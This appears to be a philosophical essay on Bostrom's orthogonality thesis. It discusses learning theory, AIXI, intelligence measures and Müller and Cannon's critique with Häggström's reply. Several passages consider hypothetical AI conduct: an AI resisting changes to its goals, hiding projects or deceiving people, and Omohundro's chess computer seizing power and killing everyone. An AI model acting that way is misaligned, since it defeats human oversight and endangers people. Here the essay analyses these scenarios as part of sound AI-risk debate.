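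Some agents want to stay ignorant of certain facts, such as who committed the crime in a detective novel they are reading. Others benefit from ignorance because of how other agents will respond to them. Bostrom mentions strategic commitments, signalling and the wishes of others. For instance, robbers have less reason to threaten a bank clerk if they can see that he does not know the combination of the safe. Bostrom notes that such cases fall outside the usual formal models, in which agents cannot observe one another's internal states and knowledge has no value for its own sake.

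He extends the point to faults in reasoning. A clever bookmaker could offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. If the agent never expects to meet such a bookmaker, removing every inconsistency may not be worth the effort. So an agent could knowingly leave some domain unexplored, or go on reasoning about it badly, and still choose its means well.

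### How a coherent agent can stay ignorant for good

In Bostrom's cases the agent has a reason not to learn, but an agent can also remain ignorant, even forever, because it sees no reason to learn.

Suppose the company is certain that the valley will not flood. The survey is then worth nothing to the company. If the surveyor predicted a flood, the company would conclude that she had made a mistake, because the usual rule for updating on evidence can never raise a probability of zero. The company's beliefs are coherent and its choice follows from them, but a flood could still destroy its factory.

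An agent can stop learning even if it takes every possibility seriously and so is never completely certain about rivers. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers. The player can discover how well a lever pays only by pulling it, so each pull is both a bet and a test of that lever.

Here is an invented example of how the player can go wrong. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B pays either 1 or nothing, and the player thinks B is equally likely to pay out 80% or 30% of the time. The player also discounts future payoffs by a tenth for each pull of delay.

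B's expected payout is 0.55, a little less than A's. The player should still try B first, because he can keep using it if it seems to be the good kind. If the first pull pays nothing, the chance that B is the good kind falls from 50% to 22%, and its expected payout falls to 0.41. Another pull of B would then earn him 0.19 less on average than a pull of A, and what he might learn from it is worth less than that, so he switches to A. He learns nothing about B by pulling A, so his position is the same at every later pull and he never tries B again. If B is the good kind, he will abandon it at least one time in five, and he will then earn 0.6 a pull forever when he could have earned 0.8.

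The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974, using the case of a seller who experiments with prices, that even a player who makes no mistakes can settle on the worse lever. According to Fudenberg and He's *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), this can happen under an optimal policy if the player discounts the future at a fixed rate. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes the general mechanism: once a player turns to a lever whose payout he already knows, he learns nothing that could make him turn back.

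*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a proof by F. P. Kelly that a comparable rule without discounting does lead to complete learning. A player who cares more about the future has more to gain from experimenting now. Fudenberg and He prove that, for a broad class of prior beliefs, the player's average loss shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient, whatever the levers pay.

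Patience does not help with every prior, however. In one of Fudenberg and He's examples, the player is 90% confident that lever A always pays ½ and lever B never pays anything, and spreads the other 10% over all the remaining possibilities. In fact, A always pays ½ and B always pays 1. Given his beliefs, the player should never try B, however patient he is. He reasons that if his main hypothesis is wrong, A will probably pay something other than ½ at some point, which would refute it without his giving up a payment to test B. It therefore always seems better to wait. But A keeps paying exactly ½, and each payment makes him more confident that B never pays.

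Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study a seller who can choose any price within a range and learns about demand only from her own sales. She knows that demand changes with price along a straight line, but not the line's height or slope. They prove that if she discounts the future at all and prices optimally, then in nearly every case she will never learn the true slope. As she becomes more confident, she changes her price less and less, and she learns very little about demand at other prices from sales at a nearly constant price. She can work this out before her first sale, so she can be certain in advance that her best policy will leave her with a false belief.

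Her error may be small, since the theorem applies to any departure from the true slope, but it can be substantial. In simulations with a true slope of −1, sellers who began fairly confident that the slope was −1.5 typically ended with estimates near −1.57 after a thousand rounds.

Unlike the man who keeps getting petrol from the bar, this seller may never get a surprising result. If she is wrong about both the slope and the height of the line, the two errors can cancel out at the price she charges. She then predicts her average sales correctly and has no sign that anything is wrong. She would discover the errors by charging very different prices, but she does not think it worth the lost profit.

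### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

We can test whether these players and sellers are simply not intelligent enough by considering AIXI, the mathematical model that Armstrong used in his defence of the orthogonality thesis. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a description of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate and revises these probabilities as it observes more. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, discounting later rewards. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe it as the most intelligent agent on a measure that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, which scores agents by how well they achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

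AIXI never gives a possible environment a probability of zero, so it cannot make the company's mistake of being certain there will be no flood. But its starting probabilities depend on which programming language its designer chooses. They usually favour environments that a short program can generate, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with a bad choice of language, AIXI may never explore.

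Their proof starts from any fixed behaviour that a computer could follow, such as always pulling lever A. It then describes a hostile environment, which matches the ordinary mixture of possibilities as long as the agent keeps to this behaviour but never rewards it again once it does anything else. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that AIXI begins 91% confident that it is in the hostile environment. If it departs from the fixed behaviour, it expects a reward of at most 0.09, because there is a 91% chance that it will get nothing. It should therefore keep to the behaviour if it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so.

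AIXI's belief in the threat does not weaken with time. As long as AIXI conforms, the hostile environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so nothing it sees can favor one over the other. Only disobedience could reveal that the threat is empty, and AIXI always expects disobedience to be a mistake. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect a "dogmatic prior", because AIXI will follow any arbitrary doctrine as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so.

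An agent like this can perform very badly. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which AIXI earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, it may stick to a policy that gets only a third of them right, when guessing at random would get half. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards its own policy will bring, but not how much better it would do by acting differently. Bostrom includes skill at prediction in intelligence, but an agent can be excellent at predicting the results of actions it takes and poor at predicting the results of those it never tries.

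Caring about the future does not cure a dogmatic AIXI's ignorance and may even cause it, since the agent has future rewards to lose. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI that cares only about its next reward predicts sequences well, because a threat of later punishment cannot deter it. Rothschild's seller, by contrast, stays ignorant because she does not care enough about the future.

Leike and Hutter call their dogmatic prior unnatural, and nobody would choose it except to prove a point. But they add that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which priors are natural. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still listed the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may fail to behave optimally in the long run. Agents that seek something other than reward can have the same problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any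 continuous utility function, and a severe enough threat should deter an agent with other goals in much the same way.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests having a variant of AIXI occasionally take random actions, which would make it nearly optimal in the long run, though slightly short of optimal because the random actions never stop. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to overcome any prior, but only by taking actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. In a world where some mistakes are permanent, an agent that tried everything once might not survive long. An agent designed to explore in this way also no longer does what it expects to be best, so its designers would be correcting its beliefs by making it less instrumentally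 rational.

### Possibilities the agent has never conceived of

AIXI at least has the right hypothesis somewhere on its list, but real agents' lists are incomplete. Suppose nobody at the company has ever thought about floods. They have not assigned a flood any probability, not even the zero that would mean they judged it impossible, so they cannot use the formula to calculate the value of a flood survey.

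Good's theorem does not cover this case, because it compares acts across possibilities that the agent already has in mind. Skyrms extends it to very loosely defined ways of learning, including thinking about a subject and hoping for an insight. But his agent must still have probabilities for the relevant states of the world and must expect its change of mind to be an improvement. Ahmed and Salow mention work by the economist John Geanakoplos in which "failures of imagination" are among the faults that stop the theorem from holding.

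An agent can also overlook what follows from things it already believes. Everitt and colleagues point out that probability theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, which no real agent does. Their example is betting on the fiftieth digit of pi before calculating it. The company's engineers might know how much rain falls in the hills and how narrow the valley is, but never have considered the two facts together.

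A prudent company can partly prepare for this by allowing a small chance that the valley has a problem nobody has thought of. If it puts the chance of such a disaster at 1%, finding out would be worth up to 0.7 units, as with a 1% chance of a flood. The company won't know whom to hire from a general suspicion, but the suspicion is still a reason to walk around the site and talk to people who live nearby, which is often how people discover problems they had not imagined.

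### What the agent must already suspect

A critic of the orthogonality thesis might argue that a capable agent would investigate any domain that bears on its goal, and so could not stay ignorant of morality if morality mattered to what it was doing. The plausibility of this argument depends on what "bears on its goal" means. Floods bear on the company's goal even if no one there has thought of them. If the critic means it in this sense, the claim is false, because a coherent agent may see no reason to investigate something that will ruin it.

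The claim is much closer to the truth if the critic means domains that the agent thinks might bear on its goal. Suppose the agent also thinks that what it learns could change what it does, that the gain is worth the effort and resources, and that investigating is not too dangerous. If it still does not investigate, it is failing by its own standards.

Greater capability makes these conditions easier to meet. A more capable agent can usually do research with fewer resources, and it may have far more at stake. A perfect survey is worth 0.7 units to a company with one factory if the chance of a flood is 1%, and it is worth as much to an agent planning ten thousand factories in the same valley if the chance is only one in a million. Bostrom likewise expects an agent to value improvements to its own mind very highly if its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence.

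A capable agent would also learn a great deal without looking for it. The players and sellers in these models learn only from their own choices, and Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or competitors' actions could change their conclusions. An agent that could read what people have written would eventually come across floods. The critic is therefore probably right in practice about ordinary facts about the world. Although the results about bandits and AIXI show that coherence does not guarantee learning, they do not show that an agent with many sources of evidence is likely to stay ignorant.

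Moral truths, if there are any, are a harder case for the critic. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to learn what people believe about right and wrong, since people might help it or get in its way. But if it thinks that the truth of those beliefs makes no difference to the number of paperclips, it will place no value on finding out whether they are true, just as the company places no value on the surveyor who is right 60% of the time.

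The agent might instead suspect that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, which would give it a reason to avoid learning them. Good's theorem assumes that the agent expects to keep choosing by its present goals after it learns something. If a paperclip maximiser expected moral knowledge to weaken its goal, it would have Bostrom's usual reason to protect that goal, so the knowledge would have negative value for it even if acquiring it used no resources. A critic who believes in such truths therefore cannot rely on the value of information to lead the agent to them, and the agent would have to come across them while looking for something else.

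## How ignorance of one domain limits the goals an agent can achieve

Bostrom is right that an agent can be extremely intelligent overall and still fall short in a particular domain. But an agent that cannot cope with a domain will be bad at achieving any goal that depends on it. If stopping people from interfering requires an understanding of morality, an agent without that understanding may be much less dangerous than Bostrom fears.

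### How an intelligent agent can fail completely somewhere

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward from the environment. It always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments, so each environment in effect sets its own goal. The agent might have to win at chess in one environment and guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed in another.

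An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation of what it has seen.

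As Leike and Hutter explain, weights of this kind add up to at most 1. This limits how much an agent can lose by failing in any one domain. Suppose that environments with a combined weight of 0.05 require an ability the agent lacks, and that it earns nothing in them. It could have earned at most 1 in each, so it loses at most 0.05 overall.

An agent that earns nothing in one domain can still outscore an agent with no gaps. If the weights add up to 1, with 0.05 on that domain, and the first agent averages 0.9 everywhere else, it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A rival that averages 0.8 in every domain scores 0.8.

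Legg and Hutter give the example of an agent competent in only one domain, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It did extremely well in that one complex environment but could do nothing except play chess, so it scores very low on their measure of intelligence. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, repeats the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

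The penalty for a gap may be far smaller than 0.05 if the domain is complicated. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure because environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments take more. An environment containing human societies presumably takes a long program to describe, so an agent could be useless at dealing with people and still score close to the maximum.

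We should not read too much into these percentages, however, because a domain's weight depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Leike and Hutter prove that for any behaviour a computer could follow, even doing nothing, some choice of language makes it almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. We therefore cannot use the measure to determine whether morality is a small domain or a large one. It does show that an agent can have a high average while failing completely in some domain, which is all Bostrom's remark requires.

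An agent can perform well on average across domains and still fail to achieve its goal, if that goal lies in a domain where it performs badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note whenever the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will certainly say "yes", but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

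Conversely, an agent loses nothing by misunderstanding things that do not affect its reward. Another of their examples is a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent cannot do badly there, even if it has no idea what it will see next.

### Which goals a gap rules out

A critic writing on an online forum used this dependence to argue that Bostrom's thesis is narrower than it looks. Bostrom says that an agent with a blind spot *could* have impeccable instrumental rationality. The critic agrees, but adds that this depends on the agent's goal. If the goal requires good predictions or plans in the domain where the agent is blind, the agent cannot pursue it very intelligently. On this view, "more or less" in Bostrom's statement of the thesis covers many more exceptions than he suggests.

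An agent that cannot understand chemistry will be bad at designing medicines, even if it is brilliant at everything else. This does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, because another agent could want to design medicines and also understand chemistry. The thesis is only that some possible agent combines the goal with high intelligence.

To find a real exception, the critic needs a goal that an agent could not keep if it had the knowledge required to achieve it. Chemistry does not seem to provide one, since learning it does not stop anyone from wanting to make medicines. Morality might provide one if moral truths motivate everyone who understands them. An agent might then keep wanting to turn people into paperclips only if it failed to understand something it needed to know to do so.

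### The man who does not mind pain on Tuesdays

The critic first tests the argument on Bostrom's example of an odd but intelligent agent. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

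Suppose that on Monday he has to book an operation. The hospital has no anaesthetic on Tuesday, so the operation would cause 50 units of suffering. On Wednesday it would cause 2. He chooses Tuesday. Whether this is a mistake depends on what he is trying to minimise:

| Operation | Suffering over his whole life | Suffering on days other than Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 50 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 2 |

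If the man wants to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he has planned very badly, as the critic argues. A commenter in *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, similarly argued that someone who leaves future Tuesdays out of his calculation gets the wrong answer. But if the man wants only to avoid suffering on other days, he has chosen correctly, and counting future Tuesdays would give him the wrong answer.

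Parfit's description fits the second goal better. He calls the indifference "a bare fact" about the man, who knows that Tuesdays exist and has counted his pain correctly. The man lacks a concern rather than the ability to achieve his own goal. Someone who had miscalculated would make the same booking but, unlike Parfit's man, would ring the hospital to change it if a friend pointed out the 50 units.

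Another difficulty for Parfit's man is that his preferences change at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes his earlier and later selves as effectively at war. On Monday he would accept up to 2 units of pain to secure the Tuesday appointment, but on Tuesday morning he would accept up to 48 to postpone it. Suppose he accepts 1 unit on Monday to get the appointment and 10 on Tuesday to get out of it, then has the operation on Wednesday. He suffers 13 units in all, 3 of them on days other than Tuesday. If he had booked Wednesday at the start, he would have suffered only 2, so he has done worse whether or not Tuesday's pain counts.

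He can avoid this without changing what he cares about. If he foresees on Monday how he will feel the next day, he can make the appointment impossible to cancel or book Wednesday instead. Another commenter in the Danaher discussion suggested that he would go further and make himself stay indifferent even on Tuesdays. In each case he needs to predict his own behaviour well, and his indifference doesn't prevent that.

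The philosopher Sharon Street considers a man who remains indifferent to Tuesday pain even when Tuesday comes. During an operation that day, he might feel detached from the pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, and so hardly suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that this man is no longer a good test, because his pain really is less bad on Tuesdays. Even someone who wanted to minimise lifetime suffering might then be right to schedule the operation for a Tuesday. The post instead imagines a machine that can produce exactly the same suffering on any day, if necessary by convincing the man that Tuesday is Wednesday. If he still chose intense suffering on Tuesday over moderate suffering on Wednesday, he would be truly indifferent to Tuesdays and, the post concludes, irrational.

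Bostrom can accept that verdict, because it concerns what the man cares about. Parfit distinguished two theories of rationality. On the instrumental theory, no desire is irrational, and people should do whatever best fulfils their present desires. On the critical theory, reason may require certain desires. Parfit preferred the critical theory and thought one could add to it a requirement to care equally about every part of one's life. The man who does not care about Tuesdays would break that requirement, but he could still fully satisfy the instrumental theory.

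According to Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, the philosopher David Sobel defends the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you already have a reason to help bring it about. Sobel compares this to the ordinary principle of taking the means to one's ends, since both help people achieve what they care about. On his view, the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony, because on Tuesday he will certainly want it to stop. The man's planning might then be faulty even by the standards of instrumental rationality.

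Shemmer replies that this argument is circular, because it assumes that a person's future concerns already count now. If you expected to become obsessed with money in old age, but such a life didn't appeal to you, it would be odd if you had to start saving now for that future person's sake. Under Sobel's principle, an AI that expected its designers to change its goals would also have a reason to start serving the new goals in advance, whereas Bostrom expects it to try to prevent the change.

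### From predicting people to caring about them

The critic then applies the same reasoning to an AI whose plans would seriously harm people:

1. People would try hard to stop the plan, so the AI must predict what they will do.
2. People's behaviour depends so much on moral truths that nobody can predict it accurately without grasping those truths.
3. Moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them.
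4. The AI therefore comes to care about acting morally, and changes its plan so that it does not harm people.

If the argument works, an AI with Bostrom's gap in knowledge would not understand people well enough to defeat them, and filling the gap would remove its desire to do so. Paperclip maximisers might still be possible, but people could stop them.

The critic assumes step 3 for the sake of argument and admits to wanting the conclusion to be true. Even granting step 3, the critic allows that an AI might not need to predict people in three situations:

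- Its effects are so small or subtle that nobody will notice them.
- Its effects are so remote that people will notice only when it is too late to respond.
- It is so powerful that nothing people do can make a difference.

The critic does not think these exceptions weaken the argument much. Small effects matter only if they build up into something larger. An AI that wanted to hide a large project would need to understand people well enough to know what they look for and what makes them suspicious. An AI that tried to manipulate public opinion gradually would also need to understand people. The critic replies that no AI too powerful to stop exists yet, and that if one ever does, it will already be too late.

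That last reply concedes a good deal, because the orthogonality thesis is about possible agents. An AI that could safely ignore people would be an example of what Bostrom describes, even if no one has built it. The critic's argument is better understood as being about how an AI could become that powerful. If people still control the factories and power stations, an AI has to deal with those people first. The critic therefore suggests that it may be safer to build a superintelligence while people are still in charge than after they have handed everything over to less capable systems, which it might be able to take over without understanding anyone.

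An AI might also need only a rough understanding of people. Predicting that they will resist being killed takes little moral insight, since fear explains it well enough. If the AI could defeat every kind of resistance, it would not need to know which kind people would choose. The critic's argument applies best to an AI strong enough to threaten people but still forced to negotiate with them, deceive them or guess their next move.

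### Knowing what people believe is right

Step 2 is doubtful even for an AI that has to predict people in detail. To predict what people will do, it needs to know what they believe is right, which is different from knowing what is right.

Suppose an AI wants to build a dam that would flood the graveyards of two towns. People in one town believe it is wrong to disturb the dead, and people in the other think it is harmless. The AI can predict protests in the first town and none in the second, and it would make the same predictions whichever town was right. Similarly, a swindler may know exactly which promises honest people will keep, and make his living from that knowledge.

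We might distinguish descriptive knowledge of morality from moral knowledge. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has excellent descriptive knowledge but is not motivated by it. The critic's argument works only if an agent cannot have enough descriptive knowledge without moral knowledge.

In some subjects it may be impossible to predict people's beliefs without knowing the subject yourself. To predict what total a good accountant will get for a long column of figures, you have to add up the figures. A list of the accountant's past answers will not help with a new column. A moral realist could say that people's moral views work in a similar way, though less reliably. On this view, people came to reject slavery because it is wrong and they gradually realised it. An AI that had only memorised people's past opinions might then be surprised by their reaction to something new, whereas one that had worked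 out the moral truth would predict it. The critic argues from cases like this that accurate predictions in unfamiliar situations require moral knowledge, even if only implicit.

But people make far more mistakes about morality than accountants make about addition, and anyone who wants to predict people's behavior has to predict those mistakes too. An AI that knew only the moral truth would have been very bad at predicting how people behaved in a society that accepted slavery.

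An agent can also work out what a way of thinking implies without adopting it. A scholar who does not believe in a religion can often say what its law would require in a new case. An AI could reason about morality in the same way and conclude that thoughtful people will eventually object to its plan. It could then treat this as a fact about people to take into account, like the weather.

A defender of step 3 might answer that an AI like this has not grasped the moral truth, because anyone who did would be motivated by it. This may save step 3, but only by making step 2 less plausible, since the AI has predicted people's reactions without grasping the moral truth in that sense. The critic needs a single kind of understanding that is both necessary for prediction and sufficient for motivation. Implicit knowledge of morality may be enough for prediction, but the critic concedes that it might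 not motivate.

The critic could instead argue that merely working out the correct moral verdicts always brings some motivation. Then the swindler has some motivation to be honest, but evidently he wants the money more. A paperclip maximiser could likewise have some motivation to stop and still carry on, so step 4 follows only if that motivation is strong enough to override its goal of making paperclips.

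### Allowing the gap or denying it

The critic is replying to Bostrom, whose defence of the orthogonality thesis allows a dangerous AI to have a gap in its understanding. Yudkowsky defends the thesis without assuming such a gap. He argues that if a person paid by aliens to make paperclips could overcome some obstacle, so could an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser can have reason to study electromagnetism even if it has no interest in knowledge for its own sake. Critics who expect it to neglect the subject believe that studying it would lead to more paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent maximiser could see that as well as they can. The same argument applies to moral philosophy if reading it would help the agent predict people.

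According to Yudkowsky, a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, which plan would produce the most, and how people would react. It never has to determine whether paperclips are better than people, so it can take someone apart for their atoms without making any judgement, right or wrong, about the value of human life.

This argument is convincing about which questions the agent has to answer, but less so about how easily it could answer them. Someone paid to make paperclips can often guess how others will react by imagining how they would feel in the same situation. An agent with no moral feelings would need another method, perhaps building a detailed model of a human mind. People sometimes do something similar when buying presents for someone whose tastes they do not share. If building the model took a lot of extra work,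 the strong form of the thesis would be false, since it says that wanting paperclips adds no difficulty of its own. Even then, the agent might become good enough at predicting people to be dangerous.

The comparison also shows more about making plans than about carrying them out. Someone might accept a fee to work out how to turn a city into paperclips, but refuse to do it for any amount of money. If moral truths do motivate whoever understands them, an agent that wanted paperclips might refuse for the same reason.

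One of Yudkowsky's simpler arguments does not settle whether this could happen. He points out that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so there are many chances for at least one to have any given property. A sceptic replied in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on his article, that there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorisations. Similarly, a theorem might rule out certain goals for very capable minds, however many minds are possible. Yudkowsky answered that he had stronger arguments, including the mathematical models of self-modifying agents.

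Bostrom's defence assumes less than Yudkowsky's, because it is compatible with the claim that moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. Yudkowsky calls this claim "universalist moral internalism", to distinguish it from the more common view that a person who sincerely calls something right is partly saying that it motivates them. He accepts that his own position contradicts the universalist claim. A defender of that claim could say that a paperclip maximiser does not truly understand morality, even though it predicts people perfectly, or that its lack of understanding must make it less capable.

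The forum critic is right that the gap in moral understanding that Bostrom describes limits what an agent can do to people, if the gap makes the agent worse at predicting them. But an agent that lacks only the part of moral understanding that motivates, and can predict people just as well without it, is no less dangerous than Yudkowsky's agent.

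## Whether the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

If a machine is clever enough to take over the world, we might expect it to be clever enough to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk avoids this problem only by using the word "intelligence" in two senses. The two philosophers reconstruct the case as follows:

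1. There is a realistic chance that people will build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which means that it might lead to human extinction.

The first premise is an old idea. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without Bostrom's qualifier "more or less". Müller and Cannon think each premise is true if we interpret it charitably, but that the two need different interpretations.

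### One word, two meanings

They take the first premise to be about general intelligence, the kind people have. A superintelligence would have more of it in practically every field. They take the second to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself.

An argument fails if a word changes its meaning halfway through. Banks are good places to keep money, and otters sleep in banks, but it does not follow that otters sleep in good places to keep money. In the same way, if instrumental intelligence is the only kind that can be combined with any goal, we cannot conclude that a machine with general intelligence might have any goal.

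Müller and Cannon point out that if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would be true of only that part of general intelligence, so the inclusion does not help the argument. Similarly, an editor needs to be able to type. A person can type at any speed however little grammar they know, but a superb editor must know grammar, because editing involves more than typing.

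The obvious remedy is to use the word in one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon sum up the difficulty in a small table, where the question marks are their own:

| Sense of "intelligence" | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to spend her life counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. An intellect far better than ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis might say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that reflection would never lead them to revise a goal, or that they would revise it but not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes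 reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments".

Humans show that intelligent agents can change their goals, but not that all of them would. Bostrom's thesis requires only that one highly intelligent agent could still want paperclips, and that agent might be perfectly able to reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon read the thesis as denying "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", a much stronger claim than Bostrom's.

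### Looking beyond the board

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first one. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it is no threat to anyone. A chess program has no information about the world outside the game, not even about what the pieces look like. It is hard to see how such a program could become dangerous just by getting better at chess.

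The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described how a chess computer might become dangerous. Its goal is to play chess as well as possible, and after much self-improvement it realises that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help. It might study its opponents' psychology to find ways of weakening their play. It might even conclude that the safest plan is to divert all the world's energy to itself or kill everyone.

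Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is dangerous because it no longer considers only chess moves. They call what an agent treats as relevant to its problem a "frame", and think moving between narrow and wide frames is an important part of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. She may also see that something more important needs her attention and leave the game.

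Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between the two senses with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, a problem that hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what her problem is as the battle develops, and she may decide to withdraw and lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that an account of intelligence that describes both as just "problem solving" misses this difference.

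Müller and Cannon then apply this to a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine told to fetch coffee would protect itself because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In their view, a machine that can realise this can widen its frame, and they see no reason why it could not go further and consider whether its goal is a good one.

The general is a poor example of this last step because her final goal never changes. She gives up the battle to win the war, and she would be reflecting on her final goal only if she asked whether the war should be won at all. Omohundro's computer is similar, since everything it discovers about electricity and its opponents teaches it how to play better chess. The adult who lets the child win does put something above winning, but she cared about the child before the game began. When she considered the wider frame, she remembered another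 goal she already had, whereas the chess computer has no other goal.

"General" can mean able to deal with many kinds of problem, or able to judge one's own final goals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses the word in the first sense, counting an agent as generally intelligent if it can achieve many different goals in many different settings. Omohundro's computer needs this breadth to be dangerous. Müller and Cannon have to show that an agent cannot have this breadth without also coming to judge its own goals, and that the judgement would affect what it does.

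### What a Go player could think

Their main argument for this is another imagined machine, "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved version of the program AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence. People who worry about AI expect it to have thoughts like these:

- I can win if I bribe my opponent, so I will rob a bank to get the money.
- I cannot win if someone turns me off.
- The more I dominate the world, the better my chances.
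- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances of winning.

But Müller and Cannon say that the same people must suppose that other thoughts are not accessible to the machine:

- It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
- World domination would involve suppressing others, which may mean suffering and violations of their rights.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
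- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

They ask why a machine that can realise what is relevant to winning would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. They think any line between the two kinds of realisation is arbitrary.

The question is a good one for some of the thoughts on the second list. A machine that planned to dominate the world would need to know that doing so would make people suffer, because suffering people may fight back. An agent that wanted to win at Go could also use the thought, from the full list, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, since inconsistent goals might lead it to undo its own work. The orthogonality thesis does not require us to make the absurd assumption that a superintelligent machine could not think of these things.

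### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, makes this reply in more detail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He points out that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true.

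Every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligent Go player. People can consider whether it is better to keep a promise, and a superintelligence by definition has all the meaningful cognitive abilities that people have. Häggström says that if Müller and Cannon mean the machine could not even entertain such thoughts, they are wrong about what their opponents believe.

Strong accessibility is different, because intelligence does not make every conclusion easier to reach. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept because it is false. So if a superintelligent Go player does not accept some claim about promises, the claim might be false and the player too intelligent to accept it.

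Whether such a claim is false depends on what its words mean. Müller and Cannon's second list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström says that to an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If everything else is equal, the agent wins the same number of games, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero and the agent would correctly reject the claim.

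This answer works only because Häggström has replaced the claim's normal meaning with something about Go. In an online discussion of their paper, the two philosophers said that by "maximal overall utility", a phrase from another thought on the list, they meant what Jeremy Bentham meant: as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. But Häggström also considers this meaning. The Go player could work out that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, and that it would break more of the Ten Commandments. It would still carry on, because it cares about Go and not about pleasure or the Ten Commandments.

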